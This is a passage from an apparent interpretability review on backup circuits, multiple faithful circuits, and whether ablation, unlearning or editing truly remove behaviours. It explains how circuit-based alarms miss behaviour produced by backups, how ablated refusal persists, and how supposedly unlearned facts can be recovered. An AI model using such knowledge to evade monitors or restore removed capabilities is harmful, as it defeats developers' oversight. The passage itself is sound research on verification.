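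The selected heads also made the circuit more complete. The researchers measured incompleteness as the difference between how much removing the name-movers lowers the full model's margin and how much it lowers the circuit's. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the ablation reduced it further, to 0.18. This test is much easier to pass than completeness as Wang and colleagues define it, because it removes only one set of heads.

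### Other mechanisms and models

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so the researchers needed a different standard for comparison. They ablated a primary set, fixed one other head's output at its value in the intact model, and measured how much further performance fell. They did this for four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, with three types of prompt for each.

The rank correlation between this measure and the conditional co-ablation score was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.2 for name-movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. A correlation this weak suggests the score carries some information about which heads do the repairing, but too little to identify them reliably.

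The researchers also tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family on random token sequences that repeat once. They removed each model's top four induction heads, along with ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in all eight models. Averaged across model families, they did 6.7 times as much, although Qwen2.5-7B alone raised that average considerably. Heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model averaged 6.9 times as much, so it isn't clear that conditional co-ablation has an advantage over that score outside GPT-2 small. The test also measures only total damage, which can be large even when the removed heads have nothing to do with repair.

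### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup circuit and did not find one. They studied how models choose between a person and a thing to complete a sentence. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should lead to a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" should lead to one like "storm". They tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

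For each model, they used gradients to rank the connections between components, then took the smallest set of top-ranked connections that restored at least 85% of the preference for a person when pasted into a run on the other sentence. The resulting circuits contained 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Ablating the top 20 connections left less than a tenth of the preference in every model.

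Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit and repeated the search on the remaining connections. The best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the preference in any of the four models. When they removed only the top 20 connections and searched again, the best new circuit restored between 2% and 6%.

They conclude that there is no strong, compact backup, but they note that redundancy could be spread over a much larger set of connections, or might appear only with other sentences or a different measure of success.

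Another reason for caution is that removing the connection from the input to the first MLP layer could also disable a backup. This connection is among the most important in these models, and a backup in a later layer might need the information it carries. Similarly, someone who removed GPT-2 small's entire "Mary" circuit, including the S-inhibition heads, could easily miss the backup name-movers. Removing only the later parts of the animacy circuit would be a better test for backups of those parts.

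The choice of replacement value is also a problem. When Punzo and colleagues ablated a connection, they replaced its value with the one from the opposite sentence. This removes the signal for "engineer" and also adds one for "storm", which a backup would have to overcome.

### What a failed search rules out

One successful ablation can show that a backup exists, but a search that finds none is evidence only about the sets and types of component, the prompts and the replacement values it tested.

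The meaning of a failed search also depends on whether the behaviour survived the original ablation. If it disappeared on every prompt tested, nothing took over on those prompts, and no search is needed to show this. If it survived, something in the model is still producing it, so the failure shows only that the search missed it. For example, GPT-2 small still gets 71% of the prompts right after its name-movers and all eight documented backups are removed.

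If a researcher ablates every set of up to three heads and the damage always equals the sum of the single effects, then no two or three heads are interchangeable on those prompts, at least under that ablation. But four interchangeable heads would pass the same test, because at least one of them would always be intact.

Random sampling is much weaker, because if you drew a million random sets of eleven heads from GPT-2 small, the chance that any of them would be exactly the name-movers and their documented backups is about one in nine billion.

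These counts cover only attention heads, although neurons can compensate too. The 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer form about 60 million pairs. At the speed reported for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B, testing them all would take about four months.

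## Different circuits that reproduce the same behaviour

A model can have several faithful circuits for one behaviour without having any backups. Suppose components A and B each add 2 to the margin between "Mary" and "John", and component C subtracts 2. These amounts are fixed, and no component takes another's output as input.

| Components left running | Margin |
|---|---|
| A, B and C (the full model) | 2 |
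| A alone | 2 |
| B alone | 2 |
| B and C | 0 |

A and B each reproduce the full model's margin alone, so the model has two faithful circuits with no components in common. But removing A from the full model reduces the margin to 0, because C cancels B and nothing compensates. Each circuit also passes the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, since removing its only component leaves a margin of 0 in both the circuit and the model. In an OR gate, by contrast, either input alone is faithful but incomplete.

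Two circuits can both be faithful even if the intact model uses only one of them, because ablating everything outside a circuit can activate a dormant backup. In the toy network of McGrath and colleagues, f contributes nothing in normal use. But running f alone means setting x to zero, which activates f, so it reproduces the output.

### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subset of its neurons and connections as a separate network and found 85 that got every answer right.

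They then tried to work out which algorithm each circuit uses. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "either input but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For each neuron, they listed the gates consistent with its activations. The average circuit had 536 valid interpretations.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow it to one either.

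The circuits probably differ less than their number suggests. A perfect circuit with one harmless connection added is counted as a separate circuit, so many of the 85 may be near-duplicates. These networks are also tiny. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits.

### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

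In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that differ as much as possible. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, including on the "Mary" task, and used a method that learns an on/off switch for each of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

Two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections share 96 of them, or 4.1% of the 2,351 connections found in either circuit. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scores the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 connections, roughly half as many.

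These circuits don't act as backups for each other. Removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. This resembles the example with A, B and C, in which B works alone but not alongside C. The second circuit may also need some of the 96 shared connections.

Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that both circuits are active when the model runs normally. Their tests can't establish this, because running either circuit alone zeroes about 96% of the model's connections, which gives the remaining components inputs very unlike their usual ones. The 4.1% figure also understates how similar the circuits are. Of the components that appear in either circuit, 64% appear in both, so the circuits differ mainly in how they connect those components.

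Across 20 runs with the overlap penalty, the circuits averaged about 930 connections and had only 11 in common. Those 11 alone got over 90% of the prompts right, and three of them got 86.7%. The three form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output.

Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model. The chain supplies the words for the head to copy or suppress but no information about where to attend, so the head probably attends evenly to every position. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" appears twice. If this is right, the chain finds the answer differently from Wang and colleagues' circuit, using a head that normally lowers the answer's score.

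Removing any one of these three connections from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. After they split the prompts by the order of the names, they found working circuits without these connections. Whether a connection seems necessary can therefore depend on how broadly the researcher defines the task.

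The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the output they must reproduce. With another search method, circuits that only had to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every token, the lowest overlap was 34%.

### The existence theorem

Chen, Jin and colleagues also present a proof that low-overlap faithful circuits exist. It has four premises:

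1. The residual stream is a plain sum without normalization, and ablating a connection deletes its term.
2. Each connection has a fixed effect on the logits for a given prompt, so a circuit's total effect is the sum of these, give or take a small error η.
3. The model's top answer leads by at least γ on every prompt, and every circuit's logits stay within δ of the full model's, where δ is less than γ/2.
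4. Two sets of connections with little overlap have total effects that differ by at most δ.

If every logit changes by less than γ/2, the top answer still has the highest logit, so both circuits give the same answers as the full model.

The proof supports premise 4 with a counting argument that divides the range of possible total effects into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell. If there are enough circuits per cell, some pair in one cell must also have little overlap.

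Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Being in the same cell shows only that two circuits' outputs agree, and both could give the wrong name. The counting therefore doesn't show that each circuit is within δ + η of the full model. That bound has to come from premise 3, which already assumes that the circuits are faithful. Taken literally, premise 3 would imply that even an empty circuit is faithful.

Premise 2 is doubtful too, because it rules out self-repair. A linear approximation around the full model is also unlikely to hold after 96% of the connections are removed. Premise 1 leaves out the final normalization, which can itself cause repair.

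The counting argument works only for very few prompts. For circuits with about 1,220 of 32,500 connections and at most 4.1% overlap, it requires fewer than roughly 10¹¹ cells. If a single connection can change the margin by δ, each prompt multiplies the number of cells by about 2,400, even if we track only the margin, so the number exceeds this limit at the fourth prompt. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for low-overlap circuits than the theorem is.

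### Every subset of a neuron group

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Rather than using Goodfire's neurons, Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in four smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

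In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose a country's capital from two options. Zero-ablating the 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zero-ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions (resample ablation) had almost no effect.

The two ablations give different results because the neurons' values are nearly the same on every question. The values have a typical size of 2.53 and typically differ from their average by only 0.12. Zero ablation removes a fixed offset that the model relies on, as Wang and colleagues warned it might, while resample ablation replaces the offset with almost the same value. A researcher would therefore include these neurons in the circuit for naming capitals when using zero ablation but not when using resample ablation.

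The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values on the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the first step's answer, such as "Simba". For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset of neurons that had this effect contained 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models.

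In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. The test shows only that these subsets can disrupt the answer, not that they can produce it, so they don't count as alternative faithful circuits.

The result doesn't require redundancy either, since the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. Any four can then overcome a margin of 1.9, and the group can be split into three sets of four that share no neurons. Overcoming a margin of 4.9 takes ten neurons, so any two sets of ten must overlap.

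The data fit this explanation. Separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the study is small, so this pattern needs a proper test.

### One mechanism with many descriptions

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. Niu also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. The team studied five Pythia models on a copying task. The model sees five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and must produce the target.

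The researchers made versions of the task with rarer and more common words and extracted 75 circuits. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different word frequencies overlapped by 36.6% on average. Two circuits for the same frequency, found with fresh samples of words, overlapped by only 38.5%, so the low overlap between frequencies is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

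Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections that appeared in circuits for only one frequency to the connections common to all the conditions. The added connections helped with words of other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as with words of their own, depending on the model, which suggests that they were not specialized for one frequency. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

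As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, which the models implemented with different groups of components. The same tests detected the difference, so they can identify separate mechanisms, at least when the difference is clear.

The explanation is plausible because the search removes connections one at a time, so a small change in the data can determine which of several redundant connections it keeps. The circuits also don't seem to be independent routes to the answer, since removing any one of them reduced copying accuracy to zero or near zero.

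Similar accuracy on rare and common words is weak evidence that two circuits compute the same thing, because two different ways of copying could both work on all words. The researchers got better evidence by swapping the models' internal values between runs on words of different frequencies, and found that the values were interchangeable. They did not test for differences between token positions or inside individual components.

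The single-mechanism explanation probably accounts for much of the variation between repeated searches. It fits the three-connection circuit in GPT-2 small less well, because that circuit seems to choose between the names in a different way. Knowing that two circuits have different connections isn't enough to tell whether they use different mechanisms.

### Consistency and specificity

Calling something "the circuit for addition" suggests that the model uses it for most additions and not for unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both claims on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

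When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, a task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an example. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks, largely because different tasks' circuits shared many MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components in the circuits were MLP layers.

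Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's neurons, but the task's circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for an example. Switching from layers to neurons therefore doesn't by itself produce a circuit that is both general and specific.

The scoring method also matters, and could change a circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits found by the first method and a second method for the same task overlapped by only 23%, whereas the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. With the second method, the difference between the effects of removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's rose from 0.7 to 5.4 points.

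### "The circuit" as a module in a proof

A proof can treat a circuit as a module if it specifies the circuit's components and connections, and the values that replace everything else. A correct proof about that module still holds if there are other faithful circuits. But an argument that refers to "the circuit for this behaviour" can switch from one circuit to another without readers noticing.

Suppose one researcher proves that circuit A matches the model's outputs, and another proves that circuit B doesn't use a person's nationality. Even if both call their circuit "the circuit for loan decisions", these proofs don't show that the model's loan decisions are independent of nationality, because neither researcher has proved both properties of the same circuit.

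Two circuits can agree on every test prompt and still behave differently on other inputs. If the three-connection circuit in GPT-2 small works by lowering the score of the more frequent name, it would favour "John" in a longer passage that mentions "Mary" more often. Another circuit that matches it on every test sentence might still choose "Mary" there. A proof about how one circuit behaves on longer passages would not apply to the other circuit or to the full model.

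Claims about the intact model's output do not require a unique circuit if they rest on a bound of the kind that Hadad and colleagues define. If two circuits each stay within δ of the full model on every input in Z, they differ from each other by at most 2δ on those inputs, however few connections they share. A proof can use either circuit as the module, provided that it uses the same one throughout and accounts for the error δ in its conclusion.

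The bound doesn't show that the chosen circuit is the only part of the model that contributes to the behaviour, or that the circuit contributes only to that behaviour. In the opening example, A matches the full model exactly, but B still adds 2 to the margin.

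## Which safety claims fail when a behaviour has backups

A proof about one circuit can support a claim about the full model's output even if the model has other faithful circuits. But many safety claims are about something else, such as what the model does after a developer switches the circuit off. Suppose researchers have found a circuit that a language model uses to recite people's phone numbers. They could make any of these five claims about it.

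| Claim | Example | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | On every prompt in a stated set, the model recites a number only if the user asks for one | The intact model, with all its components, meets this condition |
| Sufficiency | The circuit alone recites the same numbers as the full model | The circuit matches the model when everything else is ablated |
| Removal | Ablating the circuit stops the model from reciting numbers | No other component produces the behaviour once the circuit is off |
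| Monitoring | If the circuit is inactive, the model is not reciting a number | No other component produces the behaviour on any input that leaves the circuit inactive |
| Replacement | A cheaper circuit with nearly the same output can take the original's place | The rest of the model still works with every output that the cheaper circuit's contract allows |

The specification and sufficiency claims don't require the behaviour to have a single location. A proof of a specification covers every component, including backups, and a circuit can be sufficient even if other circuits are sufficient too.

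The removal and monitoring claims need the "nothing else" half of the single-location assumption. The replacement claim can hold even if other components contribute to the behaviour, but only if a small change in the circuit's output can't cause a large change in what they contribute.

### Testing the claims on a toy network

The toy network of McGrath and colleagues is small enough to check all five claims by hand. Let the input u be 1 if the user asks for a phone number and 0 otherwise, and let the output y be 1 if the model recites a phone number.

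x = u

b = 0 if x = u, and b = u otherwise

y = x + b

Here x is the primary component and b is the backup. The intact network recites a number when, and only when, the user asks for one, so the specification claim holds.

The sufficiency claim also holds, because b is 0 on both inputs. Zero, mean and resample ablation therefore all replace b with 0, and x alone still gives y = u.

The removal claim fails, and how it fails depends on the value that replaces x.

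| Value of x | y when u = 0 | y when u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 (mean ablation) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Its value on the other input (resample ablation) | 1 | 1 |

With zero ablation, b supplies whatever is missing, so the output doesn't change. Mean ablation makes both outputs wrong but keeps them 1 apart, so a later component could still distinguish the two inputs.

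With resample ablation, x becomes 1 when u is 0. The backup then outputs 0, because it can add a missing signal but can't cancel a false one, so the network recites a number the user didn't ask for. The output is 1 for both values of u, so it no longer depends on what the user wants.

The behaviour therefore survives one ablation but not another, although both disable the same component. Ahmad and colleagues make a similar point about real models when they treat each ablation as a dose of the signal. A removal claim has to specify the replacement value. A developer who releases a model with the circuit permanently off can do this easily, because the developer chooses the value.

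For the monitoring claim, suppose an alarm sounds when x is 1. In the intact network, x is 0 only when u is 0, and then y is also 0, so no alarm means the network isn't reciting a number. But if someone fixes x at 0, the alarm never sounds, while b still produces the behaviour. A developer who zero-ablated the circuit and kept the alarm as a second safeguard would be protected by neither.

The alarm can also fail in an unaltered network if another path handles some ordinary inputs. Suppose a third input, u = 2, represents requests in a language the primary component doesn't recognise, so x stays at 0. The backup then outputs 2, so y is 2 but the alarm doesn't go off.

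The replacement claim fails because of a tiny error. Suppose the contract allows the new component's output to differ from u by up to 0.01, and the component outputs 1.01 when u is 1. Since x no longer equals u exactly, b switches on and adds 1, so y is 2.01 instead of 1, an error of 1.01.

The two-part argument of Daggitt and colleagues would have revealed this problem. Its second part requires a proof that the system is safe with every component that meets the contract, and no such proof exists for this network. The mistake is to skip that part, or to prove it only with b fixed at 0, its usual value.

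### What changes if the backup responds gradually

A transformer can't contain a switch that depends on exact equality, because the outputs of its layers change continuously with their inputs. A component could still respond very steeply, but the responses that researchers have measured are mostly gradual. A closer imitation of the 70% repair that McGrath and colleagues measured in their model's middle layers would be:

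b = 0.7 × (u − x)

In the intact network, b is still 0. Setting x to 0 now gives y = 0.7 when u is 1, so the ablation removes only 30% of the signal. If the model recites a number whenever y is above 0.5, it will still recite one after the ablation, and the removal claim fails as before. An alarm on x would also still miss the recitation.

The replacement claim does much better. When x is 1.01, b is −0.007 and y is 1.003, so the backup shrinks the error instead of multiplying it. This compensation makes a behaviour harder to remove, but it also makes the network more tolerant of small errors.

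Some later components that Ahmad and colleagues measured pass a signal on instead of opposing it. A component that added 0.7 times the error would turn 1.01 into 1.017. A proof of a replacement claim therefore needs an upper limit on how strongly later components can react to any output the contract permits.

### Removing behaviours from real models

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads removed or changed specific capabilities. However, the researchers ablated the heads to locate the capabilities, and they contrast this with unlearning, which aims to remove information reliably. A large drop in performance can be good evidence that some heads matter, but it doesn't show that the capability is gone.

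In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) removed a direction from the residual stream instead of ablating components. When a request is slightly inappropriate, such as asking for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, Llama 3.3 70B often asks a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream just before the model responded to each of 50 prompts, then found the direction by subtracting the average for the other prompts from the average for those that led to a clarifying question.

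To test whether the model needed this direction, Jalal-Kamali removed it from the stream at all 80 layers while the model responded to 50 other prompts. Removing it at only one layer would have let later layers write it again. Jalal-Kamali then repeated the experiment with the two sets of prompts swapped.

| | Clarifying questions, first test | Clarifying questions, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
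| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Estimated direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The direction clearly matters, but the model still asked some clarifying questions without it. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction accounts for most, but not all, of the behaviour.

The remaining questions don't prove that the model has a backup, because the estimated direction may be imprecise. The two sets of prompts gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.82. If each was the true direction plus independent error, removing one would leave about 40% of the true direction's length in the stream, and the model could have been using that remainder.

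The replacement value matters here too. When Jalal-Kamali subtracted a large multiple of the direction at one layer, the model asked no clarifying questions on the 50 test prompts. Subtracting that much removes the signal and also pushes the model towards answering, much as resample ablation can give the toy network a false signal. The result might satisfy a developer who wanted to stop the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour depends on that direction alone.

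In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) ablated small groups of neurons involved in refusing harmful requests. In one model, this changed the wording of most refusals, but the model still avoided helping with nearly all the requests. Someone who tested only for the usual refusal phrases would have wrongly concluded that the ablation had removed refusal.

They suggest that the neurons control fixed wording, while a more general tendency to warn about harm is spread through the rest of the model. If so, refusal can survive ablation of the neurons without a dormant backup, because the second mechanism is already active. The result also depends on the prompts and the scoring, since the same ablation had a much larger effect on the small set of prompts used to find the neurons.

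Liu and colleagues used another ablation in a smaller model to reduce sycophancy, here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user keeps objecting. The model stopped doing this on the 30 questions they tested, but it also became worse at correcting a user's mistake in a single exchange. The claim that the ablation removed the behaviour held in this small test, but the assumption that the ablated neurons did nothing else was wrong.

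### Unlearning and editing

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer outputs particular information, without retraining it from scratch. Model editing means changing what a model outputs for a particular fact, for example so that it completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". Both usually change the model's weights permanently, and researchers often judge them by whether the old answer has disappeared from the output.

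A second toy network from McGrath and colleagues shows why that test is weak. Replace the backup with a component that always cancels x:

f = −x, so y = x + f = 0

The output is 0 on every input, as it would be if x didn't exist. But x still carries the information, and anything that weakens f brings the behaviour back. An unlearning method that creates a component like f would pass a test of the output without removing anything.

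Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found something similar in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They edited the models with ROME and MEMIT, two popular methods that change weights in the MLP layers. After editing, the models preferred the original answer to the new one in at most 7.2% of cases.

They then used 3,000 edits to find a fixed set of weights in an edited layer that would undo the edits when set to zero. The set made up 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights. Zeroing the same set after edits to other facts made the models prefer the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases. Those other facts played no part in choosing the set, so it couldn't contain their original answers, and the information must still have been in the edited models.

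Holmov and colleagues explain that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, which later attention heads pick up in place of the original fact. They connect this to the Hydra effect, since both suggest a model can retrieve a fact by more than one path.

The experiment is stronger evidence that the facts survived than that they survived in a backup path. ROME and MEMIT add a change to the existing weights, so the original fact could come from the weights in the edited layer that the researchers did not zero. MEMIT also edits several layers, and in GPT-2 XL the researchers zeroed weights in only one of them, which makes it less likely that the other edits had overwritten anything.

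*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that certain attention heads stayed active in models that appeared to have unlearned some information, and links their activity to the information's return.

To test whether unlearning changes the weights that hold the information, researchers need to know which weights those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) decided in advance which weights would hold it. They trained two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of made-up people. They split the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

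They then used three existing methods to remove the details of half the groups. For each method, they scored how it had changed each weight and calculated the probability that a weight holding the unwanted details would score higher than another weight. Chance is 0.5, and the best method reached only 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. A method that was given the locations of the weights holding the addresses reached 0.915, but the best existing method suppressed the addresses in the output almost as well.

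The difference showed up when the researchers trained the models a little more on other people's details. Models edited with the method that was given the location generally leaked the fewest of the supposedly removed email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, the best ordinary method did equally well. A clean output is therefore weak evidence of removal, although changing the wrong weights doesn't always lead to a leak.

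*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers could accurately identify where they had inserted information, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights also depended on the unlearning method and the kind of information. The two papers may not conflict, since knowing the location could help without being enough to choose the best edit.

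The reverse inference, from a successful edit to the behaviour's location, is even weaker. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given place in a model and found that the best edits at randomly chosen places could change the behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. Success at a chosen place is therefore little evidence that the behaviour was there.

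### Adding the backups to the circuit

The most direct way to repair a removal claim is to enlarge the circuit. If the circuit in the first toy network includes both x and b, zero-ablating it removes the behaviour, because y = 0 on both inputs. Monitoring also improves, because the output must be 0 when both components are 0.

This approach requires finding every backup, and the backups may have backups. The enlarged circuit would fail in the same way if a third component output u whenever x + b differed from u. In GPT-2 small, much of the behaviour remains after the name-movers and all the documented backups are removed. Proving that the behaviour is gone would require removing a blocking set, which is a set of components without which no faithful circuit remains.

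Larger circuits also tend to do more than one job, so ablating more components makes the removal less targeted. GPT-2 small's backup heads, for example, copy names in ordinary text, and ablating them to remove one behaviour would damage others.

Another option is to intervene before the paths separate. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the MLP layers where a model looks up a fact from the later components that extract the answer. It hypothesizes that edits at the lookup stage are more robust, because an edit at the extraction stage leaves the fact in the residual stream, where another component could extract it.

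In the toy network, this would mean stopping both x and b from reading u. If both receive 0 instead, y is always 0 and the backup can't restore it. But other behaviours may also need u. For example, a model has to recognise that the user has asked for a phone number to explain why it won't give one.

### Moving the contract downstream

For replacement claims, a better remedy is to write the contract for the residual stream after the last backup instead of for the circuit's own output. In the toy network, the contract would require x + b to be within 0.01 of u. The replacement that outputs 1.01 would then fail, because b brings the total to 2.01. A developer could meet the contract by replacing both components together, without having to prove how much each contributes.

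An alarm could read the stream at the same point. It would detect the behaviour whether the primary component or a backup produced it, even if someone had disabled x. The developer would only need a point that comes after all the backups, not a list of them.

A contract may have to extend very late into the network to cover a behaviour's backups. Two of GPT-2 small's documented backups, heads 11.2 and 11.9, are in the last of its twelve layers, followed only by one MLP layer and the final normalization. The MLP layer and the normalization can also compensate for an ablation, so a contract that covers all the known compensation is effectively about the model's output. Proving it means analysing almost the whole model, which is the main thing a module was supposed to avoid.

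A contract on the residual stream also needs a precise description of how the behaviour is represented there. In the toy network, it is a single number. In a language model, it might be a direction that researchers have estimated from examples. Such an estimate can fall short, as the clarifying questions that survived in Llama show.

### Restricting the claim to the unmodified model

A more modest response is to limit the claims to the intact model. The specification and sufficiency claims do not change. The monitoring claim can also hold if a proof covers every path the model might use on the stated inputs, not just the circuit.

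A proof about the original model can't establish a claim about removing or replacing a component, because that claim is about a modified model. A developer could instead treat the ablated model as a new model and prove a specification for it, for example that it never recites a phone number on any prompt in a stated set. That proof would be valid however many backups there are, but it has to cover every component that still runs, so identifying the circuit no longer makes the proof easier.

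The restriction also means that the guarantee may no longer hold after the next update. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, removed facts one at a time from three small models. In one model, removing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris raised the loss on that fact from 0.05 to 8.9 nats. A loss of L nats corresponds to a probability of e⁻ᴸ, so the typical probability of each token in the answer fell from about 95% to about 0.01%.

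Schessl then removed a fact about the Colosseum and another about insulin. The loss on the Eiffel Tower fact fell to 4.9 nats, although nobody had tried to restore it. This was a partial recovery at most, since the fact's probability was still only about 0.8%. A second model also partly recovered the fact, and the third had barely learned it to begin with.

The order of the removals mattered too. In one model, removing the Eiffel Tower and Louvre facts in one order left the Colosseum fact with a loss of 0.85 nats, while the opposite order left it with 6.5. The study is small, with six facts and no repeated runs, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger models. But it shows that a later edit to something else can invalidate a test or proof of removal, so developers would have to repeat it after each change.

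How quickly this happens may depend on the kind of circuit. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits in MLP layers tend to stay where they are during further training. The paper uses this stability to explain why choosing weights by location seems to work well for unlearning factual knowledge, which relies mostly on MLP layers, even though it did not help in the paper's more general tests. An old description of an attention circuit is probably less reliable, but even a circuit that stays in place could acquire new backups.

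### Confining a behaviour during training

All of these responses start from a finished model, but developers could instead choose in advance where training puts a behaviour. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes selective gradient masking, in which examples of unwanted knowledge mainly update a designated set of weights that developers can later remove. The researchers used it to train a model on Wikipedia and then removed the model's knowledge of biology. For a given loss of biology knowledge, this model kept more of its other knowledge than models trained with biology articles filtered out.

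The method also tolerates some labelling mistakes. When the researchers left some biology articles unlabelled, training on them still mostly changed the designated weights. One explanation is that once those weights hold some biology knowledge, training on further biology articles tends to build on them, which helps keep the knowledge in one place.

Boglioni and colleagues recommend something similar for sensitive data, because they doubt that ordinary training always stores information in a few identifiable weights. Their results give this recommendation some support. When they used a method that was given the information's location, a simple technique removed the details effectively, although the model still leaked a few of them after further training.

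This method requires developers to decide what they might want to remove before they train the model, and to label enough examples of it. That is easier for a subject such as biology than for a behaviour such as deception, which could appear in almost any kind of text. The method also doesn't help with models that have already been trained.

Masking also does not prove that the knowledge is absent from the other weights. Unlabelled articles that mostly update the designated weights also update the others to some extent, and a model might work out some of the removed facts from related ones it has kept. Masking makes a removal claim more likely to be true, but proving the claim would still require analysing the remaining weights.
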